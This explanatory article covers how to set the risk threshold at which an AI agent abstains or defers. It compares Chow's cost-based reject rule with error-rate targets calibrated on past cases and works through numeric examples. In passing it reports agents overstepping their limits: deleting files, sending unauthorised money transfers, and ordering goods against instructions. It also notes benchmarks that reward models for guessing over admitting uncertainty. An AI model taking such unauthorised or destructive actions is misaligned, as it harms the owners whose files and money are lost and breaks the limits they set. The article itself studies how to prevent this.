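# Chow's reject rule and error-rate targets: how to set the threshold at which an AI agent abstains

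## What an abstention threshold decides

An abstention threshold is the level of risk above which an AI agent stops acting by itself and either hands the case to a person or falls back on a safe default, such as doing nothing. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, send messages or move money as well as produce text. Stopping in this way is called abstaining or deferring, and older papers call it "rejection". The threshold determines both how many mistakes the agent makes and how many questions people have to handle. Raising it leads to more mistakes but fewer questions.

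Suppose an agent runs errands for a small company, and the owner tells it to delete last year's drafts and pay the printer. The agent finds forty files that look like drafts, one of them with "signed" in its name, and two invoices from the printer for the same amount. For each task, it can act or ask first. Asking takes a minute of the owner's time, or delays the printer's payment by a day if the owner is on a plane. Deleting a signed contract would be worse than either, and paying twice probably would be too.

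*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of paired tests for agents of this kind, counts a refusal or a request for clarification as abstention. It does not count stopping partway without explanation, or acting first and objecting afterwards. In one of its tasks, seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The threshold therefore has to apply before the agent uses a tool that changes something, such as delete_file or send_email. Looking up a file or checking a balance changes nothing, so the agent can do a good deal of this before deciding whether a case is too risky.

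### Costs and risks

Let e be the error cost, the loss from acting wrongly, and d the deferral cost, the loss from abstaining, both measured relative to acting correctly. Suppose a question costs the owner $1 of attention and a wrongly deleted draft costs $20 to restore. Then e/d is 20, so avoiding one error is worth up to 20 deferrals. The owner doesn't need dollar figures, only a sense of how many interruptions they would accept to avoid one mistake.

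In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) place the cost of a rejection between that of a correct prediction and that of a wrong one. They add that most authors treat this cost as constant, though in reality it may vary. For an AI agent, it varies when the owner is sometimes on a plane and can't respond.

The conditional risk of a case x, written r(x), is the probability that acting on x is an error. If some errors are worse than others, r(x) is the expected loss instead. Each case has its own conditional risk, which might be 30% for the second invoice and 0.1% for a file called draft_3_old. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons why it can be high. The evidence may be ambiguous, as with the twin invoices, or the case may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

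Over a run of cases, coverage is the share on which the agent acts, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, define selective risk as the expected loss from the accepted cases divided by the coverage. Deferred cases don't count toward selective risk, so it stays the same whether the people who receive them handle them well or badly.

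An agent has to estimate r(x) because it can't observe it directly. Its stated probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, about 2% of the actions to which it assigns a 2% chance of error should turn out wrong. To calibrate a threshold, by contrast, the designer moves the cut-off until the error rate on a set of labelled past cases, the calibration set, is acceptable. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that this often requires only that the scores put the cases in the right order.

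### Day one

Suppose the errand agent's probabilities are calibrated and it proposes 1,000 actions on its first day. Of these, 600 have a 0.5% chance of error, 250 have 2%, 100 have 10% and 50 have 40%. If the agent acts on everything, the owner should expect 3 + 5 + 10 + 20 = 38 errors, more than half of them from the 50 riskiest actions. The table shows what happens that day as the agent defers more of the groups, starting with the riskiest.

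| The agent defers | Actions taken | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1,000 | 100% | 38 | 3.8% |
| the 50 actions at 40% | 950 | 95% | 18 | 1.9% |
| the 150 actions at 10% or more | 850 | 85% | 8 | 0.9% |
| the 400 actions at 2% or more | 600 | 60% | 3 | 0.5% |
| everything | 0 | 0% | 0 | undefined |

The first 50 deferrals avoid 20 errors, or one error for every 2.5 questions. The next 100 avoid 10 errors, or one for every 10 questions. After that, avoiding one error takes 50 questions in the 2% group and 200 in the 0.5% group. Few owners would want either end of the table. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea in their scoring. Each task has one version on which the agent should act and another on which it should abstain. An agent earns credit only for getting both right, so one that always acts and one that always refuses both score zero.

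Selective risk is an average over actions with different chances of error. In the second row, the owner could truthfully report an error rate of 1.9%, although 100 of the 950 actions taken each had a 10% chance of being wrong. The table's figures also depend heavily on calibration. If the actions marked 2% really went wrong 6% of the time, the third row would have 18 expected errors instead of 8, and the owner could not detect the problem from the agent's scores until the mistakes were found.

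### Two ways to set the threshold

One approach, Chow's rule, sets the threshold from the losses the designer assigns to an error (e) and a deferral (d). The agent acts when the conditional risk of error is below d/e and otherwise abstains. If an error counts as 20 times the loss of a deferral, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, so on day one the agent defers the 150 actions with a risk of 10% or more. Counting each deferral as one unit, the day's loss is 150 for the deferrals and 8 × 20 = 160 for the errors, or 310 in total. Acting on everything would give a loss of 760, and deferring everything would give 1,000. Under this rule the designer does not choose the error rate, which depends on the ratio of the two losses and the mix of cases.

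The other approach starts from a target error rate, α, the highest the designer will tolerate. Under the error-rate rule, the agent acts as often as it can while keeping selective risk at or below α, and the designer finds the threshold on a calibration set. On day one, the agent defers the 50 riskiest actions if α is 2% and the 150 riskiest if α is 1%. (These figures assume that the agent acts on or defers whole groups of actions. Franc and colleagues let it choose at random among borderline cases, which at 2% would allow two of the 50 through as well.) The designer doesn't have to specify how bad an error is. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Classification with Reject Option*. They prove error rates for binary classifiers without assuming a particular distribution for the data, only that every ordering of the examples is equally likely.

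Both approaches go back to work on machines that read print. VisionBib's annotated bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues* credits C. K. Chow with introducing rejection into classification. Chow's 1957 paper, *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, dealt with characters corrupted by worn printing and noisy devices. Chow assigned weights in advance to the consequences of the system's decisions and minimised the expected risk. The paper also gives an alternative, which minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate. This differs from the error-rate rule, which fixes the share of errors rather than the share of rejections.

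Chow returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which sets out an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. A designer can use that relation to calculate the error rate directly from the reject function, which describes how the share of rejected cases changes with the threshold. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues trace most later work on the reject option to these two papers.

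### Unknown, heavy-tailed and disputed costs

The designer of a character reader could roughly assign the weights beforehand, because one misread letter is much like another. An agent with access to a file server and a bank account makes mistakes that vary widely in severity. That severity may be unknown, heavy-tailed or disputed. These are separate problems, and what helps with one may not help with another.

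The loss from an error is unknown when nobody can estimate it at the moment of acting. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus. The files were recovered through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, from November 2026, so the lasting loss was small. A month earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covered a similar deletion at the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show. The backup there had also failed, and the makers had to recut the whole season from raw footage. The losses differed because only Baude had a working backup, and an agent that hasn't checked for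 one can't tell which loss it is risking.

Franc and colleagues note that a reject cost is also hard to state when it comes in different physical units from the cost of an error. For example, abstaining may take a minute of the owner's attention, while an error may lose a contract. People can still investigate an unknown cost by testing the backup, timing the repairs, or asking the person who owns the files.

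Investigating the cost of an error helps much less when that cost is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values dominate the average or leave it without a finite value. In February 2026, a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde was supposed to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent its entire holdings, about $250,000 by the bot's own account. K99.1FM's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) adds that its builder had told it to "make no mistakes" and that it had been running for less than three days. If 999 of 1,000 botched tips lose $10 each and one loses $250,000, the average loss is about $260, and the one large loss accounts for 96% of it. An owner whose records miss that loss will estimate the cost of an error at $10 and let the agent act far too freely.

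An error rate counts every error equally, regardless of the size of the loss. It would give the same weight to two very different errors in simulations by Liu and colleagues. In one, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, two OpenAI models since superseded, made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. In the other, three models, including GPT-5.1, attempted a $5,000,000 transfer, which failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

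A cost is disputed when people disagree about how much it should count or who should bear it, and they may still disagree when every figure is known. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives a hypothetical case. A customer tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The retailer's record shows an order from the customer's account, the AI provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but none of them links the charge to the task. The sum is small and visible to everyone, but the parties disagree about whether the agent had the authority to buy the shirt, and therefore about whether there was an error to assign a cost to.

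When larger sums are involved, the same dispute directly affects where the threshold should be set. Finder, the personal-finance site that wrote the article K99.1FM carried, read the public disclosures of five platforms that offer AI trading agents to retail customers: Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull. All five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. A platform that sets the threshold on those terms loses out when deferrals delay trades and customers tire of questions, but it pays for few of the errors. The customer bears the consequences of both deferrals and errors. The platform and the customer could each honestly estimate the cost of an error and would probably arrive at very different figures.

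The Swedish case raises more than one of these difficulties. The size of the loss depended on a backup that failed, and the cause is disputed. The newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, while TV4, the broadcaster that had commissioned the show, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor".

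## The case for stating the costs: Chow's rule

Chow's rule comes from comparing two expected losses. If the errand agent deletes a file, the owner loses e when the deletion is a mistake and nothing when it isn't. The chance of a mistake is r(x), so the expected loss from acting is r(x) × e. If the agent asks first, the owner loses d whether or not the deletion would have been a mistake. Acting has the lower expected loss when r(x) × e is less than d. Dividing both sides by e gives the threshold, d/e.

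If a question costs $1 and restoring a file costs $20, the threshold is 5%. The agent deletes a file that has a 3% chance of being something other than a draft, because the expected loss from deleting it is 60 cents. It asks about a file with an 8% chance, because deleting that file has an expected loss of $1.60. At exactly 5%, both choices cost $1. Franc and colleagues note that the agent can settle ties either way without changing the expected loss, so it never needs to choose at random.

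### Why no other threshold does better

A day's expected loss is the sum of the expected losses from its cases. As long as the choice in one case doesn't affect the loss in another, choosing the option with the lower expected loss in every case minimizes the total. The table shows this for day one, counting each deferral as one unit of loss and each error as 20.

| Chance of error | Actions | Expected loss if the agent acts | Loss if it defers | Cheaper choice |
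|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 600 | 60 | 600 | act |
| 2% | 250 | 100 | 250 | act |
| 10% | 100 | 200 | 100 | defer |
| 40% | 50 | 400 | 50 | defer |

Chow's rule makes the choice with the smaller loss for each action, for a total of 310 units. Deferring only the 50 riskiest actions would bring the total to 410, and deferring the 2% group as well would bring it to 460. No rule that uses the same probabilities can get below 310, because it has to put each action in one of the two loss columns, and 310 is the sum of the smaller entries.

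This result assumes that the probabilities are right. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, object that nobody has exact probabilities in practice, so designers have to use estimates. But not every estimate has to be precise. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the example of a rejection that costs 0.2 when an error costs 1. A classifier should then accept any label with more than an 80% chance of being right, whether the chance is 88% or 96%. They therefore train classifiers to learn only which side of the threshold a case falls on. On day one, an agent could mistake a 0.5% risk for a 2% risk and still make the right decision, but if it mistook a 10% risk for a 4% risk, it would act when it should defer.

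### Counting what a correct action earns

So far we have assigned a correct action zero cost, but in practice it often counts as a gain. Guan and colleagues give the general threshold as (w_r − w_c)/(w_e − w_c), where w_r is the cost of rejecting a case, w_c the cost of getting it right and w_e the cost of getting it wrong. Subtracting w_c measures both losses relative to a correct action, so the numerator is d and the denominator is e.

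Leaving out w_c can change the threshold a lot. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, tested several sets of costs on a medical dataset for diagnosing diabetes. In one of them, correctly identifying a patient with diabetes earns 50 points, missing the disease loses 50, and rejecting the case loses 12.5. Without w_c, the threshold would be 12.5 divided by 50, or 25%. But rejecting the case also gives up the 50 points for a correct diagnosis. Compared with a correct diagnosis, rejection therefore loses 62.5 points and an error loses 100, so the threshold is 62.5%.

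The errand agent can run into the same problem. Suppose the printer takes $10 off an invoice if the company pays today, and the owner won't see a question until tomorrow. Asking then costs $11, the usual $1 plus the lost $10 discount, so a threshold based on $1 would make the agent ask far too often.

### Two kinds of error, two thresholds

An agent that sorts files into drafts and documents worth keeping can make two kinds of mistake, usually with different costs. Let p be the probability that a file is a draft. Suppose deleting a document worth keeping costs $20, leaving an old draft in the folder costs $2 in clutter, and a question still costs $1. Deleting the file has an expected loss of (1 − p) × $20, which is below the $1 cost of asking when p is above 95%. Leaving it has an expected loss of p × $2, which is below $1 when p is below 50%. The agent should therefore delete the file when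 p is above 95%, leave it when p is below 50%, and ask in between.

In general, if e₁ is the cost of wrongly deleting and e₂ the cost of wrongly keeping, the agent deletes when p is above 1 − d/e₁ and keeps when p is below d/e₂. It asks when p is between these thresholds, which is possible only if d/e₁ + d/e₂ is less than 1. If keeping an old draft cost just $1, the sum would be 1.05 and the agent should never ask, because leaving the file alone would cost no more than a question even if the agent were certain that the file was a draft.

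When the two errors cost the same, the condition becomes d/e < 1/2. With only two labels, the likelier one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the risk of choosing it is at most 50%. Once d/e reaches 1/2, acting on the likelier label never has a higher expected loss than abstaining. For this reason, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, who aim to avoid harmful mistakes, keep the rejection cost below half the error cost. The limit doesn't apply to choices among more than two options. If an agent choosing among five bank accounts gives the best candidate only a 30% chance of being right, the risk is 70%, and it should ask even if an error costs just 1.5 times as much as a question.

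Tortorella's experiment shows how much the costs matter in a two-label problem. It tested one classifier, a small neural network, with seven combinations of costs. Rejecting cases did not improve average utility in four of them, but it did in the other three, which had higher error costs. At the highest error costs, the rule rejected 70% of the patients with diabetes and 57% of the healthy ones, and average utility rose from −40.0 to −26.1. Most of the patients would have needed another test, which is reasonable if a mistake really is that costly but very wasteful if somebody has overstated the cost.

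Deferral costs can also depend on the true label. Sending an ill patient for another test delays treatment, while sending a healthy one only takes up their time. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for this case. Take the cost of missing an illness as 1, and let f be the cost of a false alarm, a the cost of deferring an ill patient and b the cost of deferring a healthy one. The system should declare a patient healthy when the probability of illness is below b/(1 + b − a), and ill when the probability of health is below a/(f + a − b). With f = 0.2, a = 0.1 and b = 0.02, it should defer patients whose probability of illness is between about 2% and 64%. The costs determine both thresholds, but different sets of costs can lead to the same behaviour, because there are three unknown costs (f, a and b) and only two thresholds.

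### A threshold that moves with the stakes

Supporters of Chow's rule point out that it adjusts to each case. Suppose the owner is on a plane, and the delay makes each question count as 6 units of loss instead of 1. An error still counts as 20, so the threshold rises from 5% to 30%. The agent now goes ahead with the 10% group and defers only the 50 riskiest actions, for a total loss of 660 units. If it kept to the 5% threshold, it would lose 1,060 units, more than if it acted on everything.

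Mistakes can also differ in size, and the model that Franc and colleagues use allows a different loss for each kind. The agent first finds the action with the lowest expected loss, then compares that loss with the cost of abstaining. Suppose one file has a 4% chance of being a set of notes that would cost $20 to restore, and another has a 0.5% chance of being a signed contract that would cost $5,000 to replace. The expected losses from deleting them are 80 cents and $25. If asking a question costs $1, the agent should delete the first file and ask about the second. No single limit on the probability of error would give that result, because deleting the first file is eight times as likely to be a mistake.

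In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz applied this reasoning to LookOut, an early software agent developed at Microsoft Research. LookOut worked inside the email and calendar program Outlook. When a user opened a message, it estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user whether to do so, or do nothing.

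Horvitz argued that an agent should act only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than not acting. This requires a value for each of four outcomes, since the user may or may not want the service and the agent may or may not provide it. Suppose unwanted help is a loss of 10 units to the user and a missed chance to help is a loss of 6. If p is the probability that the user wants help, acting has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p) and doing nothing has an expected loss of 6p. The two are equal at p = 62.5%, so LookOut should act only above that point.

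Letting the agent ask a question changes both decisions. A question might cost 1 unit if the user did want help, for the extra step, and 3 if they didn't, for the interruption. Asking then has the lowest expected cost when the probability that the user wants help is between 37.5% and 87.5%. The agent now needs two thresholds, and the one for acting without permission rises from 62.5% to 87.5%. An agent's threshold for acting therefore depends on what else it can do. A designer who gives an agent a low-cost way to ask should also raise its threshold for acting without permission.

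Horvitz expected these thresholds to shift with the user's circumstances. Unwanted help does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and less harm on a large screen, where a new window covers less of the user's work. When the user is in a hurry, a missed chance to help does more harm and the threshold falls. Users could replace LookOut's default values or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz observed that anyone who sets a threshold directly is still assuming some set of values, whether or not they have worked it out. The user studies in the paper dealt with timing, such as how long people read a message before they wanted help. They did not test whether thresholds set in this way served people better than others.

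### Putting the value judgement in the open

Horvitz's remark supports another argument for Chow's rule, that somebody has to judge how bad an error is and it's better to make that judgement where others can see it. The method that Guan and colleagues propose for unknown costs shows how hard the judgement is to avoid. It sets separate caps on the shares of positive and negative cases that a classifier may reject. In experiments with unequal error costs, they gave the positive class the lower cap because errors on it were worse. For that choice they needed to know only which error was worse, which is easier to establish than the ratio of the costs. But they still had to choose sizes for the caps, such as 10% and 20%, and a critic who thinks one error is fifty times as bad as the other can't tell whether those caps reflect that.

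In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about the tests developers use to compare language models. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The instruction didn't specify how sure the model had to be, and most tests encourage guessing, because a correct answer usually earns 1 point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. An error and an abstention each score one point less than a correct answer, so d/e is 1 and abstaining never improves the expected score.

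Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but an abstention might still score below a fair answer containing invented facts. On tests like these, a model that admits uncertainty will rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would change this while developers still compete on the main ones. They want to change the scoring of the main tests, including SWE-bench, which grades software repairs.

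They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

This is Chow's rule in terms of points. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point, so d = 1. An error loses that point plus the penalty of t/(1 − t), so e = 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t), and d/e = 1 − t. A target of 75% confidence therefore means answering when the risk of error is below 25%. The penalty for an error is then 3 points, so e = 4. (The paper prints this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The errand agent's 5% threshold corresponds to a target of 95% and a penalty of 19 points.

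Kalai and colleagues list several exams that have used the same method, deducting marks for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates can read the rules and work out when a guess is worthwhile. A language model that isn't told the penalty has to use one balance between answering and abstaining, and no single balance is best at every penalty. If the penalty is stated, a model can adjust to it, so one model could score best at all of them. Evaluators can also check whether it adjusts by comparing its accuracy and error rates across penalties.

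Results from *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) show how much the penalty matters. Zong, Li and colleagues tested small models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones. The table applies the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, which *I-CALM* did not use, to the coverage and error rates published in *I-CALM*. It compares a plain request for an answer with a prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Neither prompt mentioned a penalty.

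| | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence target | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Price of an error | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini, plain request | 0.45 | −0.06 | −1.10 | −4.20 |
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" prompt | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.35 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, plain request | 0.56 | 0.11 | −0.78 | −3.44 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, "I don't know" prompt | 0.48 | 0.25 | −0.21 | −1.58 |
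| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, both models score higher when they answer nearly everything. At a penalty of 3, a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would outscore both models given the plain request. The general instruction to admit uncertainty helps at every penalty above zero, but it doesn't specify how cautious to be. GPT-5 mini was cautious enough for a penalty of 3 but not for 9.

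Kalai and colleagues say that an ideal penalty would reflect an error's likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept somewhat arbitrary or even random targets, as long as the instructions state them. Such targets are reasonable for testing whether a model responds to a given penalty, but they don't help the owner of the errand agent, who needs a penalty that matches the actual losses. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring treats all errors as equally serious, so a wrong birthday loses as many points as a wrong drug dose.

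### Telling a model the price

Stating the costs to a language model works only if the model acts on them. Zong and colleagues tested this by stating the payoffs in the prompt. In their main comparison, a correct answer was worth 1 point, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and included five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. When a model abstained, they then had it give its best guess to see whether it would have been wrong.

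GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions under this prompt, compared with 97% under the plain request, and the error rate among its answers fell from 53% to 36%. It abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and answered 81% of those it would have got right. Zong and colleagues changed only the prompt, yet the payoff for abstaining had the strongest influence on which questions the models answered across 15 combinations of models and datasets.

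They may not have responded by the right amount. With these payoffs, abstaining loses 0.6 points compared with a correct answer and an error loses 2, so Chow's rule is to abstain when the chance of error is above 0.6/2, or 30%. If GPT-5 mini had estimated its chances of error accurately and followed the rule, every answer it gave would have had a risk of at most 30%, and its average error rate could not have been as high as 36%, apart from bad luck in the sample. Either its confidence was too high or it didn't apply the payoffs consistently.

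Zong and colleagues judged the prompt by how well the abstentions picked out likely errors, and did not add up the points. Under the announced payoffs, GPT-5 mini earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by always abstaining. The simpler "I don't know" prompt would have earned about 0.45, because it made the model abstain on 71% of the questions. The prompt with payoffs did improve on the plain request, lowering the error rate from 53% to 36%, but the payoffs are needed to see that the model was still answering too many questions.

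## The case for fixing an error rate and calibrating to it

GPT-5 mini answered too many questions even when the prompt stated the payoffs. A designer can correct this kind of overconfidence without changing the model by calibrating the abstention threshold on past cases with known answers.

### When nobody can price a deferral

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that can hand control of a car back to the driver. To use Chow's rule, engineers would have to decide how many needless handovers are as bad as one crash, and few would want to defend a particular number. They would probably find it easier to agree on how often the system may be wrong.

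In simulations by Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, the cost of abstaining strongly affected how many cases the classifier left undecided. The errand agent's first day shows the same effect. If an error costs $20 and a question costs 30 cents, the threshold is 1.5% and the agent asks 400 questions. If a question costs $2.50, the threshold is 12.5% and the agent asks 50. The owner could defend either figure as the price of a minute of attention. A target error rate may be easier to choose. If the bookkeeper who used to run these errands got about one in a hundred wrong, and the company found that acceptable, 1% is a reasonable place to start.

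Pietraszek set out two problems that don't require assigning a loss to abstaining. In the bounded-abstention problem, the classifier may abstain on at most a fixed share of cases and must minimise the loss from its errors on the rest. This suits an office where one person can check only a limited number of cases a day. In the bounded-improvement problem, the designer caps the average loss from errors per classified case, and the classifier abstains as rarely as it can within that cap. If all errors count the same, the cap limits selective risk, and the problem becomes the error-rate rule, which maximises coverage subject to a selective risk of at most α.

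In Pietraszek's version, if there are two kinds of error, the designer still has to say how bad they are relative to each other, for example that wrongly deleting a file is ten times as bad as wrongly keeping it. The designer no longer has to compare either error with a deferral.

Franc and colleagues proved that when the risks are known, the best solution is for the agent to accept the safest cases first and continue until the average risk reaches α. Suppose α is 2% on day one. The 600 actions with a 0.5% risk are each 1.5 percentage points below the target, which leaves room for 9 extra errors. The 250 actions at 2% use none of these. The 100 actions at 10% are each 8 points above the target, so together they use 8. The remaining error leaves room for two of the actions at 40%, which use 0.38 each. An agent with many trivial tasks can therefore take large risks on a few others and still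 meet the target.

### One per cent of what?

A target such as 1% also needs a denominator. Suppose the agent goes through 1,000 files, of which 980 are old drafts and 20 are signed contracts. It decides on 500 files by itself and asks about the other 500. It wrongly deletes 10 of the contracts and makes no other mistakes.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk: errors among the files the agent decided on | 10/500 | 2% |
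| Wrong-action rate: errors as a share of all files | 10/1,000 | 1% |
| Class error rate: deleted contracts as a share of all contracts | 10/20 | 50% |

The agent met a 1% target for the wrong-action rate but missed it for selective risk, and it deleted half the contracts. Neyman–Pearson classification, which comes from an older theory of statistical testing, limits the class error rate.

The wrong-action rate equals coverage multiplied by selective risk, here 50% × 2%. An agent can therefore lower it just by acting less often, and an agent that never acts has a rate of zero. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) reports both rates from a test of eleven language models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Under one prompt, the model listed the information it needed, rated its confidence in each item, and answered only if the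 average was at least 0.90.

Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, this prompt cut the share of all questions answered wrongly from 13.1% to 8.9%, a fall of about a third. The error rate among answered questions fell from 13.1% to 10.3%, or about a fifth. The second fall is smaller because the models left about 12% of the questions unanswered. Şenol treats the 0.90 cut-off as an empirical setting, so neither figure is guaranteed to hold for new questions.

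Researchers have also made mistakes in converting one error rate to another. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true one with, say, 95% probability. In a two-label problem, a designer can act on the sets with one label and defer the rest. A set with both labels always contains the true label, so all the errors fall among the other sets. If half the sets contain both labels and none is empty, the error rate among the one-label sets is 10% instead of 5%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers had used incorrect formulas for this rate. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the guarantees of different methods for language models as covering different quantities, without ranking them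 from weak to strong.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

The loosest threshold that keeps selective risk below α on the calibration set may do so by luck, because the calibration set is only a sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, adds a safety margin. The designer chooses both α and δ, the acceptable probability that the true selective risk exceeds the bound.

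The procedure ranks the calibration cases by the model's confidence and tries a threshold halfway down the list. It counts the accepted cases and the errors among them, then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below α, the procedure tries a looser threshold; otherwise it tries a stricter one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 cases take 13 steps. Because the bound could fall below the true error rate by chance at any step, the procedure allots each step a thirteenth of δ.

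Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a classifier that labelled 93.5% of the images correctly. They set α at 1% and δ at 0.1% and used about 5,000 images to find the threshold. On another 5,000, the classifier accepted 78.6% of the images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96% and got 4.9% wrong. The error rate on the new images stayed below the target at all six levels they tried.

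The second set of images served as an audit. Anyone with new labelled cases can repeat it by counting errors, without knowing how the model works or how bad the designer thinks an error is. But counting errors could not show that the designer was right to treat one error as being as bad as 20 deferrals.

The designer doesn't have to trust the model's probabilities either. The procedure uses them only to rank the cases, and the guarantee holds even if the ranking is poor. However, a poor ranking means more errors at the same coverage, or less coverage at the same target error rate. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the classifier's ordinary confidence score with one based on repeated runs in which parts of the network were randomly switched off. When the classifier accepted 60% of the images, its error rate on those images was 10% with the ordinary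 score and more than 20% with the other.

Suppose again that the actions the errand agent rates as 2% risks really go wrong 6% of the time. An agent using Chow's rule with a 5% threshold would still take them. A large calibration set would reveal the problem, because the 850 actions the agent rated safest would have an error rate of about 2.1% instead of 0.9%. A designer with a 1% target would then defer the 250 mislabelled actions as well. This works only if the calibration cases resemble the ones the agent will meet later.

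### Learn then Test

The halving search works best if selective risk always falls as the threshold gets stricter, but sometimes it rises. Suppose an agent accepts ten cases and gets one wrong. If a stricter threshold removes five of the correct ones, selective risk rises from 10% to 20%. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) that the search may therefore fail to find a threshold that meets the target.

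*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by testing each threshold separately. The designer lists the candidate thresholds in advance and, for each one, tests the null hypothesis that its true error rate is above α. For selective risk, the p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors among the accepted cases if the true rate were α. A correction for multiple tests then keeps the probability of approving even one bad threshold at or below δ. The designer may use any threshold that passes, and would normally choose the loosest. If none passes, the method returns no threshold.

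The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ equally among the thresholds. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried 1,001 thresholds on ImageNet with δ at 10%, so each would have needed a p-value of about 0.01% or less. Fixed-sequence testing is usually less demanding. The designer tests the strictest threshold at the full δ, then moves on to the next, and stops at the first failure. The designer can't approve any bad threshold without approving the first bad one in the sequence, and the probability of that is at most δ, so δ doesn't need to be divided.

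### An example with 2,000 accepted cases

Suppose the owner sets α at 1% and δ at 10%. At a threshold fixed in advance, the errand agent acts on 2,000 calibration cases and makes 10 errors. The observed error rate is 0.5%, half the target, but the owner needs an upper bound on the true rate.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a general-purpose upper bound by adding √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate, where n is the number of accepted cases. Here it adds √(2.303/4,000), or about 2.4 percentage points, which brings the bound to about 2.9%, so the threshold fails. It would fail even with no errors, because the margin alone is larger than the target. The margin is the same whether the error rate is near 0 or near 50%, although rates near 0 vary much less from sample to sample.

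The exact binomial bound uses the fact that each action is either right or wrong. It is the error rate at which 10 or fewer errors in 2,000 cases would have a probability of 10%. That rate is about 0.77%, which is below the 1% target, so the threshold passes. The equivalent p-value test gives the same result, since a true error rate of 1% would produce 10 or fewer errors only about 1% of the time, well under the 10% that δ allows. Geifman and El-Yaniv use this bound because it is the tightest available in this setting.

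The 0.77% figure applies to a single threshold fixed in advance. The table shows how many errors each procedure allows in 2,000 accepted cases, using the exact binomial calculation.

| Procedure | Share of δ for each test | Most errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold fixed in advance | 10% | 13 |
| Fixed-sequence testing, if all stricter thresholds pass | 10% | 13 |
| Selection with guaranteed risk, with 2,500 calibration cases | 0.83% | 9 |
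| Learn then Test with Bonferroni, 100 thresholds | 0.1% | 7 |

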